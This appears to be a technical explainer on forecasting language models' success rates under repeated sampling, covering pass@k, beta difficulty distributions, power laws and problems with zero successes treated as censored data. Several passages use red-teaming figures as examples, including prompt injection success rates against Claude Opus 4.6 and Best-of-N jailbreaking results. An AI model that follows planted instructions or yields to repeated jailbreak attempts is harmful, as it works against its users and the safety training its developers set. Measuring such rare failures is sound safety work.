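# Forecasting language model success rates when some problems show no successes

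## Repeated attempts and the problems that none of them solves

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same problem many times and counting the problem as solved if at least one answer is correct. Language models generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. A model that almost always fails may still succeed once in fifty tries, or once in five thousand. An evaluator who can run only a hundred attempts per problem often wants to know what share of a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a way of checking answers) the model would solve with ten thousand. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the problems on which every attempt has failed, because the problems already solved will still count as solved after more attempts.

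### Why evaluators forecast large numbers of attempts

Researchers use repeated attempts partly to learn what models can do. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

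Such gains are most useful where a machine can check the answers, as test suites do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics, because a correct answer may be hidden among thousands of wrong ones. Without a checker, much of the gain is lost. On MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when Brown and colleagues used methods such as majority voting to select one answer per problem, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

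Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. If a system fails, one would like to know whether ten times the budget would have been enough. A small experiment from October 2025 shows the kind of evidence that is typically available. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Greg Burnham randomly chose ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in every earlier run and made 100 more attempts at each, bringing the total to 132 per problem. GPT-5 solved none of them. Burnham reasonably concluded that there was no large stock of problems that GPT-5 would solve given another hundred attempts. However, 132 failures on each of ten problems do not establish whether another hundred thousand attempts would have helped.

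The other motive is risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a harmful output appears once in a million queries. A test with 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce it about a thousand times daily. The arithmetic is the same when "success" means that an attacker succeeds or that something the developer hoped to rule out occurs.

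Security testing already produces results in this form. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026) gives success rates for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The 200 failures in the coding environment suggest that the success rate there is low, but they don't show that it is zero, because an attack that works once in a thousand independent tries would still fail 200 times in a row about 82% of the time.

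### From one problem to a whole benchmark

An attempt, from here on, is one independent sampled answer from the model to one problem, marked success or failure. The success probability p is the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds; the literature also writes it pass@1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

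pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, so the problem remains unsolved more than a third of the time. The same formula gives the probability that the first success comes by attempt k, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) bases its cost calculations on this interpretation.

For a benchmark one averages over the problems. The result is coverage at k, the expected share of problems with at least one success in k attempts:

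coverage at k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

The unsolved fraction is the average of (1 − p)^k across the problems, where p is a problem's success probability. It depends on the difficulty distribution, which is the distribution of p across the problems, and for large k it depends almost entirely on the left tail, the part of that distribution close to p = 0. The budget b is the number of attempts made at each problem, and the target k is the total number of attempts per problem that the forecast is about, including those b. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses budgets averaging between 1 and 100 attempts per problem and targets between 10 and 1,000, and compares its forecasts with a held-out set of 10,000 attempts per problem.

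The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude procedures in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones, such as code repair guided by error messages, or jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that an attacker adapts after each refusal. Treating the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts is a cruder mistake, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) sets out to correct. The value of p also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, note that changing the length limit, answer parser or scoring rule changes the quantity being measured. So does changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

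Putting the average p into the formula for a single problem, without accounting for the difficulty distribution, always overestimates the success rate when problems differ and k is at least 2. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows this with a short convexity argument. The error is large for the prompt injection figures. If every target had p = 0.178, the chance of 200 independent attempts all failing would be less than one in a quadrillion, so the success rate at 200 attempts would be practically 100%. The reported rate was 78.6%. The natural explanation is that some targets are much harder than others, with the easy ones accounting for most of the 17.8% average and the hard ones remaining unbroken after 200 attempts.

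### Two estimates and one small data set

Nobody observes p. After b attempts at a problem an evaluator has only the number of successes, s. The standard way of getting from s to pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of b, so the fraction is the share of all k-sized groups of the b attempts that contain only failures. Any particular group of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected value of this share is exactly (1 − p)^k. The estimator is therefore unbiased, and it uses more of the information in the attempts than making k attempts and checking whether one of them worked. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k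 for k up to 100.

The formula works only up to k = b. You cannot choose 200 attempts out of 100, and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. Current evaluations stay within this limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), for example, uses 256 attempts per problem and reports coverage at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Singh and Singh prove that, in general, the limit comes from the counts themselves, so no other formula can remove it without further assumptions.

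The plug-in estimate does extend to any k. It substitutes the observed success rate s/b for p, giving 1 − (1 − s/b)^k. Chen and colleagues warn that this estimate is biased, and it is too low on average. For a problem with p = 0.01 and a budget of 100 attempts, the true pass@100 is 0.63, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.47 over repetitions of the experiment. The main reason is that 37% of the time none of the 100 attempts succeeds, so the estimate of p is 0 and the forecast success rate is 0 for every k.

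The running example is an invented benchmark of 100 problems, with 100 attempts at each. The model had no success on 40 of them, the zero-success problems.

| Successes in 100 attempts | Number of problems | Plug-in estimate of p | Plug-in pass@100 | Plug-in pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
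| 4 or more | 43 | 0.04 or more | 0.98 or more | 1.00 |

The unbiased estimator gives a coverage of 0.60 at k = 100, because at k = b it equals the fraction of problems with at least one success. The plug-in estimate is about 0.56, which is lower than the coverage the model has already achieved. At k = 10,000 the unbiased estimator is undefined, and the plug-in forecast is 0.60. This forecast implies that 9,900 more attempts at each of the 40 remaining problems, 396,000 in all, would solve none of them.

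The 60 problems with a success contribute very nearly 0.60 to coverage at 10,000 attempts. Some of the eight single successes were probably lucky, and the true p for those problems may be well below 0.01, but even at p = 0.001, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is about 0.00005. The forecast can therefore fall anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on the other 40 problems.

One of those 40 problems could have a p of one in a thousand or one in a million. At one in a thousand, it fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.90, and 10,000 attempts almost certainly solve it. At one in a million, it fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.9999, and the chance of a success within 10,000 attempts is about 1%. The 100 failures therefore do little to distinguish the two values, even though they lead to very different forecasts. Singh and Singh describe the sensitive region as success probabilities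 between roughly 1/k and 1/b, here between 0.0001 and 0.01. These are large enough to affect the success rate at k attempts but small enough that b attempts often produce few or no successes. They treat probability mass in this region only as a warning sign, because it does not by itself determine how uncertain the forecast is.

More attempts make lower success rates detectable, but some problems may still show no successes. In the data that Brown and colleagues released, Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted 140 CodeContests problems 10,000 times each, and Singh and Singh counted 87 with no successes. Brown and colleagues also ran all eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem.

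### Priors, posteriors and the beta distribution

To give a zero-success problem any estimate other than 0, an evaluator has to use information beyond that problem's own count. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a distribution that expresses which values of p are plausible before anyone sees the attempts at that problem. After s successes in b attempts, the evaluator multiplies the prior weight of each value of p by the probability of that result given p, which is proportional to p^s (1 − p)^(b − s). Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of p after the attempts. When s = 0, the multiplier is (1 − p)^b, which is close to 0 for values of p far above 1/b and close to 1 for values far below it. The posterior therefore has nearly the same shape as the prior for values of p far below 1/b.

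The usual choice of prior is the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The parameter α controls the shape near p = 0, and β controls the shape near p = 1. With α = β = 1, the density is flat. With α below 1, it rises without limit as p approaches 0. When β = 1, the share of the distribution below any value x is exactly x^α, so one problem in 10,000 has p below 0.0001 if α = 1, compared with about 6 in 100 if α = 0.3. A smaller α therefore means more very hard problems, and α is also called the tail exponent because it controls the left tail.

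The beta distribution is popular largely because it is convenient. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the posterior after s successes and b − s failures is also a beta distribution, with parameters α + s and β + b − s. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two. For one of the eight problems with a single success, a flat prior gives a posterior with parameters 2 and 100 and a mean of 2/102, or about 0.02, which is twice the plug-in estimate.

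A beta distribution can describe uncertainty about one problem's p or the variation in p across a benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues use it in the second way, as the difficulty distribution. If we treat a problem as a random draw from the benchmark, the difficulty distribution is the natural prior for its p.

### How the left tail produces a power law

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts, k. For most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power. The fit was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics problems. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. Most later work on forecasting coverage started from these two data sets.

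The pattern is surprising because the chance of continued failure on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that in both data sets the failure rate fell exponentially on each individual problem, as the formula requires, and followed a power law only when averaged across problems.

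Their explanation is a pair of theorems about the difficulty distribution near zero. In the first, if the density behaves like C p^(α − 1) for small p, where C is a constant, as the density of a beta distribution does, then the negative logarithm of coverage behaves like C Γ(α) k^(−α) for large k. The gamma function Γ(α) is constant for fixed α. When coverage is close to 1, its negative logarithm is nearly equal to the unsolved fraction, so the unsolved fraction follows the same power law. The second theorem is the converse. Under mild regularity conditions, if the negative logarithm of coverage follows this power law, then the density has this form near zero, with the same α.

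After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and has almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. The unsolved fraction is therefore close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero scales as p^(α − 1), that share scales as (1/k)^α. More attempts lower the threshold, but some problems always remain below it. With a beta distribution of α = 0.3 and β = 1, the unsolved fraction is about 0.22 after 100 attempts and 0.057 after 10,000. For a single problem with p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 0.37 to about 10^(−44) over the same range.

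The exponent α can be small in practice. On 128 MATH problems, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted values for seven Pythia models, ranging from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving the negative logarithm of coverage takes about 6.5 times as many attempts when α is 0.370 and about 36 times as many when it is 0.194. An error in the second decimal place of α therefore causes a large forecasting error when the target lies several orders of magnitude beyond the budget.

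The power law depends on a tail of problems with success rates near 0, which some benchmarks lack. In the jailbreaking data, attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the attack succeeding on every prompt within the sampling budget, which left no extremely resistant prompts to slow the average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) similarly shows that if the density of p vanishes quickly enough as p approaches 0, the unsolved fraction falls faster than every power of k. The unsolved fraction can also fall more slowly than a power law. The theorems assume that p has a density, so they don't cover benchmarks where some share of the problems has p exactly 0. On such a benchmark, coverage levels off at one minus that share.

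Whether a new benchmark has a power-law tail has to be tested, and the evidence so far may make such tails seem more common than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two mundane reasons for the pattern: benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to curves that come out as clean power laws.

There is also a practical obstacle, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems concern p close to 0, but b attempts cannot resolve success probabilities between 0 and 1/b. An evaluator knows how many problems fall in that lowest bin but cannot directly observe where each one lies within it. Their method fits a distribution to binned success rates, so that its mass in the lowest bin matches the observed share of problems there. In the running example, the lowest bin holds 40 problems, and the forecast for 10,000 attempts depends on how the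 difficulty distribution continues below about 0.01.

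## Zero successes as a censored observation

An evaluator can describe the attempts at a problem by counting the successes or by recording how long the first success took to arrive. Recording the wait is more natural for zero-success problems, because a zero then becomes a wait that had not ended when the evaluator stopped. Let T be the number of the attempt that brings the first success. A first success on attempt t means t − 1 failures followed by a success:

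P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p

A first success later than attempt t means t failures in a row:

P(T > t) = (1 − p)^t

Statisticians call this the geometric distribution. The average wait is 1/p, so a problem with p = 0.01 takes 100 attempts on average.

### The unsolved fraction as a survival curve

For each of the 40 zero-success problems in the running example, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 100. Such a measurement is called right-censored. *NeuralSurv* (2025) defines a right-censored case as one for which we know only the last time at which the event had not yet happened.

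Fertility researchers have worked with this kind of data for decades. *Parameter estimation of beta-geometric model with application to human fecundability data* (2014), which draws on a 1986 paper by Weinberg and Gladen, models the number of months a couple takes to conceive as geometric. Each couple has a constant monthly chance of conceiving, which varies between couples according to a beta distribution. Replacing couples with problems and months with attempts gives the beta model of a benchmark. Couples who have not conceived when the study ends correspond to problems with zero successes.

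For a randomly chosen problem, the probability that T exceeds k is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is the unsolved fraction. This is the survival function in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Forecasting coverage at 10,000 attempts from 100 attempts is therefore like forecasting hundred-year survival from a study that followed patients for one year.

We can estimate the survival curve from the data only up to b. In the running example, the unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues gives an unsolved fraction of 0.46 to 0.48 after 50 attempts, depending on how the 43 easiest problems split, and 0.40 after 100.

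The data do show how fast the curve was falling when it ended. Each of the eight problems with a single success had a 1 in 100 chance that the success came on the last attempt, so attempt 100 solves an average of 0.08 new problems. With about 40 problems still unsolved, that is a rate of 0.002 per unsolved problem, which survival analysts call the hazard. The hazard for a single problem equals p at every attempt, but across a benchmark it falls with more attempts because the model solves the easy problems first and the hard ones remain.

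An evaluator has to assume how quickly the hazard falls after attempt 100. If all 40 remaining problems had p = 0.002, 10,000 attempts would solve practically all of them. If eight had p = 0.01 and the other 32 had p = 0.000001, the hazard at attempt 100 would be the same, but coverage at 10,000 would be only about 0.68. An evaluator needs a model of the difficulty distribution to choose between these forecasts.

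### A zero does not mean that p is below 1/b

Observing no successes in b attempts does not establish that p is below 1/b. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the language of resolution, warning that with n samples per problem, a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. That is right for rates far below 1/n. But with 100 attempts and a p just under 0.01, the model has no successes only 37% of the time. Zero becomes the more likely result only when p is below about 0.007.

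Inferring a small p from zero successes is less reliable. A problem with p = 0.02 yields no success in 100 attempts 13% of the time, and one with p = 0.03 yields none 5% of the time. A benchmark with many problems in this range will include plenty that show no successes despite having p above 1/b. Problems with p below 1/b can also show successes, since one with p = 0.005 yields at least one success in 100 attempts 39% of the time.

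*Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that language models fail to produce, handles zero successes correctly. It uses 20 random samples per word and notes that a word with a 10% chance per draw will be absent from all 20 samples 12% of the time. For a word that never appears, the paper's 95% upper bound on the chance per draw is about 14%, nearly three times 1/20.

The share of zeros that come from problems with p above 1/b depends on the difficulty distribution. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, 36% of the problems with no successes in 100 attempts have p above 0.01. If p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1, only about 8% do, because this distribution has many more very hard problems.

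After 100 failures, we know that T, the number of attempts needed to get the first success, is greater than 100, so T is censored. It is a mistake to treat p, the success rate per attempt, as censored too, because the failures give only graded evidence about it. They are strong evidence against a p of 0.05, moderate evidence against 0.02 and almost no evidence against 0.001.

### Four ways of handling the zeros

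The crudest treatment is to drop the zero-success problems, which an evaluator may do because the logarithm of a zero success rate is undefined. In the running example, this leaves 60 problems and gives a forecast of 100% coverage at 10,000 attempts, but the forecast describes only problems that the model has already solved. A fertility study that excluded every couple who had not yet conceived would make the same error. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that pick up and place objects, avoids this error by keeping every run without a successful placement and recording it as one right-censored wait equal to the time allowed for the run.

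Adding pseudo-counts means estimating p as if there had been extra successes and failures. With one extra success and one extra failure, every zero-success problem gets an estimated p of 1/102, or about 0.0098. The pass@k formula then again gives a coverage of practically 1.00 at 10,000 attempts. With 0.001 of a success and 0.001 of a failure instead, the estimate is about 0.00001, and the forecast is 0.64. The 100 failures provide no basis for choosing between these pseudo-counts. Choosing a pseudo-count is equivalent to choosing a prior, since the estimate is the posterior mean for a beta prior with both parameters equal to the number added. The method also gives all 40 problems the same p, although some of them are probably a thousand times harder than others.

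Schaeffer and colleagues keep the zeros but place them in a bin. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Compute the observed success rate s/b for each problem.
2. Choose a family of distributions for p, such as a beta distribution rescaled to run from 0 to some maximum below 1.
3. Divide the possible values of p into bins, with the lowest running from 0 to 1/b, and count the problems whose observed rate falls in each bin.
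4. For any candidate parameters, compute the share of the distribution that lies in each bin.
5. Choose the parameters that make the observed bin counts most probable.
6. Use the fitted distribution to compute coverage at various k, and from that the exponent of the power law.

The estimator uses the lowest bin because b attempts cannot resolve values of p below 1/b. Binning also avoids a fitting problem: a beta distribution with α below 1 has infinite density at 0, so an evaluator cannot fit it directly to observed rates that include zeros. In survival analysis terms, the estimator treats p as interval-censored, meaning that its value is unknown but lies between two known limits. However, 100 failures do not establish that p is below the upper limit, as the previous section's figures show.

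The exact treatment needs no bins. The likelihood of a result is its probability for a given p, and for a zero-success problem it is simply (1 − p)^b. Averaging over a beta difficulty distribution gives the probability that a random problem shows no successes:

P(no success in b attempts) = B(α, β + b) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula and shows that for large b it falls in proportion to b^(−α), the same power law that governs coverage. Unlike the lowest bin, the formula accounts for zeros from problems with p above 1/b.

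Statisticians in other fields already fit waiting times this way. *Beta Survival Models* (2019) uses a likelihood that is the product of P(T = t) for each case where the event has happened and P(T > t) for each right-censored case, with each probability averaged over a beta distribution. It then uses the fitted model to project beyond the observation period. *A Bayesian Model for Online Activity Sample Sizes* (2021) applies the same likelihood to the day a person first takes part in an online activity, and treats everyone who has not taken part by the last day of data as censored.

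In the running example, we can isolate the effect of the bin with a simple calculation that fixes β at 1 and fits α only to the 40 zeros. The binned method requires 40% of the distribution to lie below 0.01, so 0.01^α = 0.40 and α = 0.199. The exact method requires a 40% chance of 100 failures in a row, which gives α = 0.181. The forecasts of coverage at 10,000 are 0.85 and 0.83, respectively. They are close to each other and far from the 1.00 that an evaluator gets by dropping the zeros.

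### Tests of the binned estimator

Schaeffer and colleagues compared their binned estimator with the usual alternative, log-log regression, which plots the negative logarithm of coverage against k on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line. They generated synthetic data with a known power-law exponent, kept only some of the problems and attempts, and checked how well each method recovered the exponent. The binned estimator's relative error was about a tenth that of log-log regression, and it reached the same accuracy with two to four orders of magnitude less computation. It also did well when the data came from a different family of distributions than the one they fitted.

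This is good evidence against log-log regression, but it doesn't test whether binning makes the fit worse. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, argue that it does. In their analysis, the bins are wider at small values of p, so the fit puts too much weight in the left tail. When they drew 10,000 success probabilities from a uniform distribution and made 100 attempts at each problem, the binned fit was visibly skewed towards zero. A fit that used the exact likelihood of every count came much closer to the true distribution.

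They also measured forecast error in a synthetic test with 64 problems and a target of k = 1,000, giving both methods four attempts per problem, or 256 in all. The mean squared error in coverage was 0.030 for the binned fit and 0.000017 for the exact likelihood. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the exact likelihood.

The gap is enormous, but the test was easy for the exact method. The true distribution was uniform, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the fitted model was correct. The target was also nearly trivial to predict, because expected coverage at 1,000 attempts under a uniform distribution is 0.999. A forecaster who ignored the data and always answered 1.00 would have had a mean squared error of at most about 0.000009, lower than that of the exact fit. The test shows that the binned fit can produce a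 left tail where there is hardly any. It is much weaker evidence about benchmarks with many very hard problems, where a forecaster has to estimate the tail accurately.

A lowest bin that ends at 1/b cannot explain the result either. With four attempts and a uniform distribution, the model fails every attempt on a fifth of the problems on average, while a quarter of the distribution lies below 1/4. Such a bin would therefore receive slightly too few problems, making the fitted left tail too light, if anything. In the running example, the binned fit likewise gave the larger α and so the lighter tail. The excess weight that Kazdan and colleagues found must come from the other bins, or from a lowest bin that ended well below 1/4.

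The size and direction of the error depend on the bin edges and the true distribution. This is a reason to prefer the exact likelihood, which has no bin edges to choose. Kazdan and colleagues derive an exact formula for a rescaled beta distribution, and an appendix by Schaeffer and colleagues contains another, so the usual reason for binning, that no such formula is available, is mistaken.

### Stopping rules and unequal budgets

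Evaluators often vary the number of attempts per problem. They may stop once the model succeeds, or make more attempts at unsolved problems. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* drew at least 16,384 samples per problem and then continued until it had 10 successes or 32,768 samples. Such a rule does not distort the likelihood for p.

Suppose one evaluator plans 100 attempts and sees exactly one success. Another plans to stop at the first success, which comes on attempt 100. The first evaluator could have seen the success on any of the 100 attempts, so the probability of that result is 100 × p × (1 − p)^99. The probability of the second evaluator's result is p × (1 − p)^99. The two expressions differ by a factor of 100, which does not involve p and disappears when the posterior weights are rescaled to sum to 1, so both evaluators should believe the same thing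 about p. If neither had seen a success in 100 attempts, the likelihood would be (1 − p)^100 under both plans.

Unequal budgets cause no difficulty either. A problem with 100 failures contributes (1 − p)^100 and a problem with 1,000 failures contributes (1 − p)^1000, each averaged over the same difficulty distribution. Kazdan and colleagues rely on this when they always make the next attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. They show that this rule only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not depend on α or β, so the best-fitting values stay the same for any given set of results. The binned estimator has no natural way to combine such data. Zero out of 100 would go in a bin ending at 0.01 and zero out of 1,000 in one ending at 0.001, and the observed rates of the solved problems would also differ in precision.

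The argument requires that the decision to stop not depend on any clues about p other than the recorded successes and failures. *NeuralSurv* states the usual assumption, called non-informative censoring, that the time when observation ends is independent of the time of the event, given whatever else is known about the case. An evaluator who reads the failed answers and gives up early on problems where the model seems lost breaks this assumption. A fixed token allowance per problem may also break it, if the model writes longer answers to harder problems and therefore gets fewer attempts at them. In both cases the number of attempts carries information about difficulty that (1 − p)^b leaves out.

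A stopping rule can also bias an estimate that would be unbiased under a fixed budget, even though it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the evaluator stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate averages about 0.047 for a problem with p = 0.01. Early successes produce estimates far above p, and long waits can't offset them because no estimate can fall below zero. The estimator of Chen and colleagues also assumes a fixed budget.

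For the Best-of-N jailbreaking data, researchers sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first successful attack or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that describing these data as independent attempts was not fully correct. They suspect that the stopping rule explains why their estimator and log-log regression agreed less closely on the jailbreaking exponents than on the mathematics ones. They propose modeling the number of failures before a success, with an adjustment for the maximum number of attempts, which amounts to treating prompts with no success after 10,000 attempts as right-censored.

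### PassUntil and the cost of waiting for a success

One way to deal with zeros is to keep sampling each problem until the model solves it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this method, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They wanted to predict a language model's performance on a task before training it, using smaller models from the same series. The smaller models scored zero on ordinary tests, which made abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Hu and colleagues suspected that the tests were just too coarse to detect small improvements.

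PassUntil samples answers one at a time, checks each one, and stops after r successes. It estimates the success rate p as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. They set r to 1 or 2 to save computation, but the estimate's upward bias is largest at these settings. For p = 0.01, the average estimate is about 0.047 with r = 1 and 0.019 with r = 2. With r of at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) would be unbiased.

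The extra sampling revealed ability that ordinary tests had missed, with success rates on the order of one in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size. Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would have a success rate of 0.05987 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The measured rate was 0.05990. Other predictions were less exact, such as 0.0031 against a measured 0.0026 on a task that asks for the film described by a string of emoji. For problems on which the small models had too few usable success rates, these predictions relied on the model's loss on the correct answer, a measure of how improbable that answer is under the model.

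The "infinite resolution" in the title of Hu and colleagues' paper requires unlimited sampling. They capped sampling at about 100,000 attempts, which leaves a problem with a success rate p of one in a million a 90% chance of showing no successes. In three of the eight tasks from a test of unusual in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt), one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the cap. The researchers left those cases for future work. With the exact likelihood, they could have kept the missing points as right-censored observations, each contributing (1 − p)^100,000.

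Raising the cap can require many more attempts, because a problem with success probability p takes an average of 1/p attempts to produce its first success. If p follows a beta distribution with α at or below 1, the average of 1/p is infinite, and the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models on MATH were all below 0.4. On a finite benchmark where every p is above 0, the expected total number of attempts is finite, but a few of the hardest problems can account for nearly all of it. In the running example, even a cap of 100,000 could require almost four million more attempts at the 40 unsolved problems, and some of them might still show no successes.

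## Choosing a prior for one problem with no successes

This section considers one of the 40 zero-success problems in the running example, without using results from the other 99 problems. The model has failed all 100 attempts at this problem, and the evaluator wants to know the chance of at least one success by attempt 10,000. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the observed success rate, 0/100, has a numerator of zero. Much of their work on it concerns medicine, where the "success" is usually a side effect that no patient has had yet.

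### The rule of three

The usual medical answer is an upper limit on p. The chance of b failures in a row, (1 − p)^b, shrinks as p grows, and the limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^b = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives b × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/b, which is called the rule of three. For 100 failures the rule gives 0.03, and the exact solution is 0.0295. Any p above the limit would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

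The rule works well for ruling out large values of p, but it doesn't provide a forecast. If p were 0.03, the chance of failing another 9,900 times would be about 10^(−131), so an evaluator who put this limit into the pass@k formula would predict certain success. The plug-in estimate of 0 is only 0.03 lower, but it leads to a prediction of certain failure.

Using the limit as a forecast causes errors even when k is only twice b. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises the idea that after n trials without an event, 3 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in the next n. Three is a limit on the expected number. The actual number varies around its expectation, so its limit has to be higher, and the paper suggests a "rule of four". With a flat prior on p, after 100 failures, the chance of at least m successes in the next 100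 attempts is close to (1/2)^m. The chance of more than three successes is therefore about 1 in 16, which is above 5%, while the chance of more than four is about 1 in 32. This calculation averages over the possible values of p instead of picking one, and a forecast for 10,000 attempts has to do the same.

### Averaging over the possible values of p

If the prior for p is a beta distribution, the posterior after b failures has parameters α and β + b. The problem stays unsolved at the target k only if the model fails another k − b times, which has probability (1 − p)^(k − b) for a given p. Averaging this over the posterior gives

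P(still unsolved at k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β + b) = Γ(β + k) Γ(α + β + b) / [Γ(α + β + k) Γ(β + b)]

The last step uses B(x, y) = Γ(x) Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mirror-image ratio, B(α + k, β) / B(α, β), to calculate the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts.

For large z, Γ(z + α) / Γ(z) is close to z^α. When b is much larger than β, the formula therefore simplifies to

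P(still unsolved at k) ≈ (b/k)^α

β has almost no effect. With α = 0.1, raising β from 1 to 10 changes the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 from 0.37 to 0.36. Nearly everything depends on α, and the failures leave α unchanged, because each one adds 1 to the second parameter and nothing to the first. An odd consequence is that a long run of failures never makes the forecast more pessimistic about the next hundredfold increase in attempts. With a flat prior, the chance of a success by attempt 10,000 after 100 failures is 99%. After a million failures, the chance of a success by attempt 100 million is also 99%.

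Statisticians use several standard priors to represent knowing nothing about p. The uniform prior, also called the Bayes–Laplace prior, has α = β = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has α = β = 1/2. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes α = β = 1/3, because the posterior then has about half its weight on each side of the observed success rate when there is at least one success and one failure. The table compares these priors with others that have smaller values of α and β = 1.

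| Prior | α | Chance of a success by attempt 10,000, after 100 failures | Total attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.99 | 200 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.90 | 400 |
| Neutral | 1/3 | 0.78 | 800 |
| Beta | 0.2 | 0.60 | 3,200 |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.37 | 100,000 |
| Beta | 0.01 | 0.045 | about 10^32 |

The last column comes from setting (b/k)^α to one half, which gives k = b × 2^(1/α). Because α is in the exponent, small changes to it change the budget enormously. An evaluator with α = 0.2 would expect even odds of a success within 3,200 attempts, while one with α = 0.01 would need more attempts than anyone could make to reach the same odds.

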